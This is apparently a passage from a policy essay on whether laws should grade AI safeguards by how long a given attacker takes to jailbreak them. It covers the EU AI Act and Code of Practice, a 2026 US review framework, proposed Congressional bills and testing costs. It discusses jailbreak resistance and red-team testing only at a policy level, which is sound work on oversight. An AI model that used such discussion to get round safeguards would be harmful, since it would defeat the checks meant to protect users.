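Certification under the Act is voluntary unless another law requires it. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 allows the European Commission to require a certificate at "substantial" or higher for certain critical products, such as smart cards. The Commission can thus make an existing level a condition of sale without rushing to write a new standard.

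A scheme for language models could copy this structure but not the AVA_VAN numbers, because a seven-hour jailbreak can fall into any of three bands depending on how an evaluator describes it. The scheme should also put the attacker's hours next to the level's name.

### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour, for example by corrupting the training data or feeding them misleading inputs. Article 15 uses "level" in its everyday sense and does not define grades or specify which attacker a system must resist, or for how many hours.

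The AI Act leaves room for grades. A developer is presumed to comply if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. A certificate under the Cybersecurity Act has the same effect for any of the AI Act's Article 15 cybersecurity requirements it covers. So a European scheme that graded resistance to attack could gain legal force without a new AI law, but none yet grades resistance to jailbreaks.

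The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for the standards, and in October 2025 they adopted faster procedures to have the main ones ready by the end of 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for most stand-alone systems, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The extra time helps companies that would otherwise have had to guess what "appropriate" meant.

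Models like Fable 5 come under a different part of the Act, which covers general-purpose AI. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to carry out adversarial testing and reduce serious risks, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. Its signatories promise safeguards that can withstand pressure such as jailbreaking, and they normally have to bring in independent outside evaluators. Each signatory also defines its own tiers of risk and decides which are acceptable, so one developer's second tier may have little in common with another's.

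Following the Code helps a developer demonstrate compliance, but it does not create a presumption of compliance as a harmonised standard would. The Code also leaves plenty of room for a weak plan. METR (2025) published a template for a company's safety framework, based mainly on the Code's safety chapter. It warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels. Any template with blanks is incomplete, but a developer could fill them in without choosing a demanding attacker.

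### The unpublished American framework

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. According to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), the National Security Agency and other bodies were to develop classified tests of cyber ability and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The final order allowed 30 days for review, down from 90 in an earlier draft. It states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

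Just Security's article argues that the review should be mandatory, because a voluntary one cannot bind a reckless developer. It considers cybersecurity a good place to start, since a model either exploits a vulnerability or doesn't. That is fair for measuring what a model can do, but whether its safeguards hold is harder to determine, because it depends on who is attacking and for how long. A capability threshold can therefore identify which models need safeguards, but not how strong those safeguards must be.

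The administration finalised the framework in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unreleased on September 10, and The Information found in November that officials were refusing to release information about it. Developers outside the process therefore cannot tell whether the framework sets any standard for safeguards.

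CAISI tests models under agreements with developers but has no power to restrict them. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) adds that CAISI is underfunded and lacks a confirmed director, and that the executive order gave the National Security Agency the main role in choosing covered models.

#### Licensing without a standard

Organisations that disagree on much else have made similar criticisms of the result. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the June export controls on Anthropic's models made the voluntary framework voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after officials agreed in July. The libertarian Cato Institute opposes drug-style approval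 for AI but considers the present system worse in some ways. It argues that a formal regulator would have to give reasons and hear appeals, whereas under the present system "no one knows what would make [models] safe enough to release."

The administration replies that the framework is voluntary. A senior official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and turned to export controls only as "a last resort". Anthropic's side disputes that it refused to cooperate. The administration also has a legal reason to prefer a voluntary system. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) found no clear authority for a president to order developers to submit their models, but thought that companies would volunteer for two or three weeks of testing to avoid blame for later cyberattacks. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against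 Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

None of this explains why the standard itself should be secret. A developer that wants to cooperate still needs to know what result would satisfy the government.

#### A written finding before a shutdown

The Atlantic Council's article proposes a minimum standard of evidence that officials must meet before they can take a widely used model offline. They would have to produce a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The shutdown order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The Commerce Department would publish its criteria in advance, including how severe a flaw must be to count as a national emergency rather than a fixable bug, and would enforce restrictions only if CAISI had issued a written finding.

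The expiry would have made no difference to Fable 5, because those controls lasted less than three weeks, but the written finding might have. Officials would have had to write down what Amazon's technique allowed an attacker to do, and Anthropic could have answered on the first day with its tests of weaker models. The wording seems too strict for some dangers, though, because a jailbreak that gave useful help with a biological weapon might cause no ongoing harm to report until it was too late. A finding that a product had failed its level in a repeated test, together with an estimate of the likely damage, would let officials act earlier and still leave the developer something specific to contest.

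The article also warns that developers may stop sharing information with CAISI if it can be used against them. It suggests the thresholds for review should not depend on what companies volunteer. A grading scheme could follow this advice by testing every model above a given level of ability, whether or not its developer has reported a problem.

### Whether the proposals of late 2026 define levels

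Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with a White House task force to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. They also agreed to have "minimum internal standards" for technical safety controls by the end of January. If each company writes its own minimum, the auditors could all report success against different standards. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

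*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Nothing in the comparison suggests that any of the bills grades safeguards by the kind of attacker they can resist.

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers write their own frameworks, within minimum federal rules | Licensed independent organisations | None for safeguards; duties depend on the developer's size |
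| MONITOR Act | The regulator, which must approve a model before release | Independent organisations | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act | The government | Government evaluators inside the companies | None reported |
| Paris Call | Nobody; it has no common risk limits | Outside testers "where appropriate" | None |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | NIST, the national laboratories and other federal agencies | Federal examiners inside the companies | Hazard levels, each with required safeguards |

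The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, uses the phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" to mean only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, although the phrase sounds like a scale. If two models had identical safeguards and an expected loss of $5 billion each, one with $50 billion of benefits would pass and one with $2 billion would fail. This may be a sensible way to decide what society should allow, but a buyer can't use it to judge how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

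The bill does have tiers, based on a developer's revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, while a "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Large developers would publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Very large developers would also be assessed by a licensed verifier, which proposes its own tests and metrics when it applies for the licence. Two verifiers could therefore measure safeguards differently unless the regulator set detailed minimum requirements. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, which Gujarat's pollution auditors lacked.

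One definition in the bill would help with the moving baseline in severity ratings. The definition excludes harm from information that people can already find elsewhere, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", the broad class that includes chatbots. A developer could not use that exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. Another clause refers more loosely to help that is "not publicly available", which would still leave room for legal dispute.

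The SAFE AI Act comes closest to requiring a common standard. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties, emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and minimum federal rules that states may exceed. Hashim and colleagues call the Act the strongest of the three bills but note that most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The agency could use that time to define assurance levels, since the draft requires the government to set safety standards.

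Supporters of binding rules have mostly argued about who should set the standard. A letter to the Senate published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asks for mandatory standards set by the government rather than AI companies, and compulsory independent audits. FAR.AI, which signed the letter, might gain work from such audits. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in regulation. The first is the need to define harms and acceptable risks, and another is the lack of independent verification of safety claims. Verifiers need those definitions to check claims against.

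Only the hazard-level framework would have agencies write a graded scale. A copy on the Washington Sun's website names no author or sponsor, so its political support is hard to judge. The framework also proposes federal examiners with full access to models and facilities, who would test whether a model's safeguards match its danger. It combines several legal uses of a level. Military buyers would require independent testing before deployment, and contractors would have to disclose the limits of those tests. Companies that misrepresented their systems' safety could face penalties for the harm that followed.

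Agencies would still have to specify the safeguards required at each hazard level. At the third level, for example, they could require a model to resist five expert teams for four weeks, which examiners could test. A requirement for "strong classifiers" would be as vague as the companies' own claims.

### Objections to putting levels in law

Levels written into a statute would soon be out of date. Forty hours of expert work may be a weak test once an AI tool can do most of it in an afternoon. The European approach keeps the numbers out of the statute and lets a technical body revise them. FRONTIER similarly requires yearly reviews of its rules and would revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier's methods became obsolete. However, its July text lets the regulator raise, but not lower, the amount of computing power that brings a model under the law. If developers learned to train equally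 dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law until Congress amended it. Contracts have a similar problem, so they should refer to the current edition of a level, not the one in force when the parties signed.

A scheme could publish the attacker, the hours, the number of tasks and the pass mark, but keep the tasks themselves secret so that developers can't train their models on them. The Atlantic Council's article takes a similar view of the classified American tests. A developer that fails needs a way to challenge the result, so an independent reviewer with clearance should be able to see the secret tasks.

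Testing costs would weigh more heavily on small developers. At the prices assumed for the draft levels, Level 2 costs about $120,000 for each kind of harm and Level 4 about $4.2 million. A developer that renewed four certificates twice a year would pay roughly $1 million a year for Level 2 or $34 million for Level 4. Level 4 would take about 10% of yearly AI spending for a company that only just counts as "large" under FRONTIER, and about 1% for one that only just counts as "very large". The law could reduce the burden by requiring high levels only for dangerous abilities, and by letting companies that build on a certified model reuse part of its result. It should not exempt small developers altogether, because a jailbreak is no less harmful when the model's owner is small, but a public fund could pay for their tests.

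Attackers can also switch to a model with weaker safeguards. Suppose that 100 people attempt an attack, and ten would succeed with the best model, six with a less capable, unprotected one, and one with no model at all. Perfect safeguards on the best model would reduce successes from ten to six, rather than to one. If the less capable model caught up, those safeguards would no longer reduce successes at all. A legal condition of release for every model above a certain ability would partly solve this problem, which a voluntary scheme or a single buyer's contract cannot do. It would not affect weights that people have already downloaded, or developers abroad who ignore the law. In those cases, strong safeguards on the leading models can at most delay successful attacks, and the length of the delay depends on how far behind the unprotected models are.
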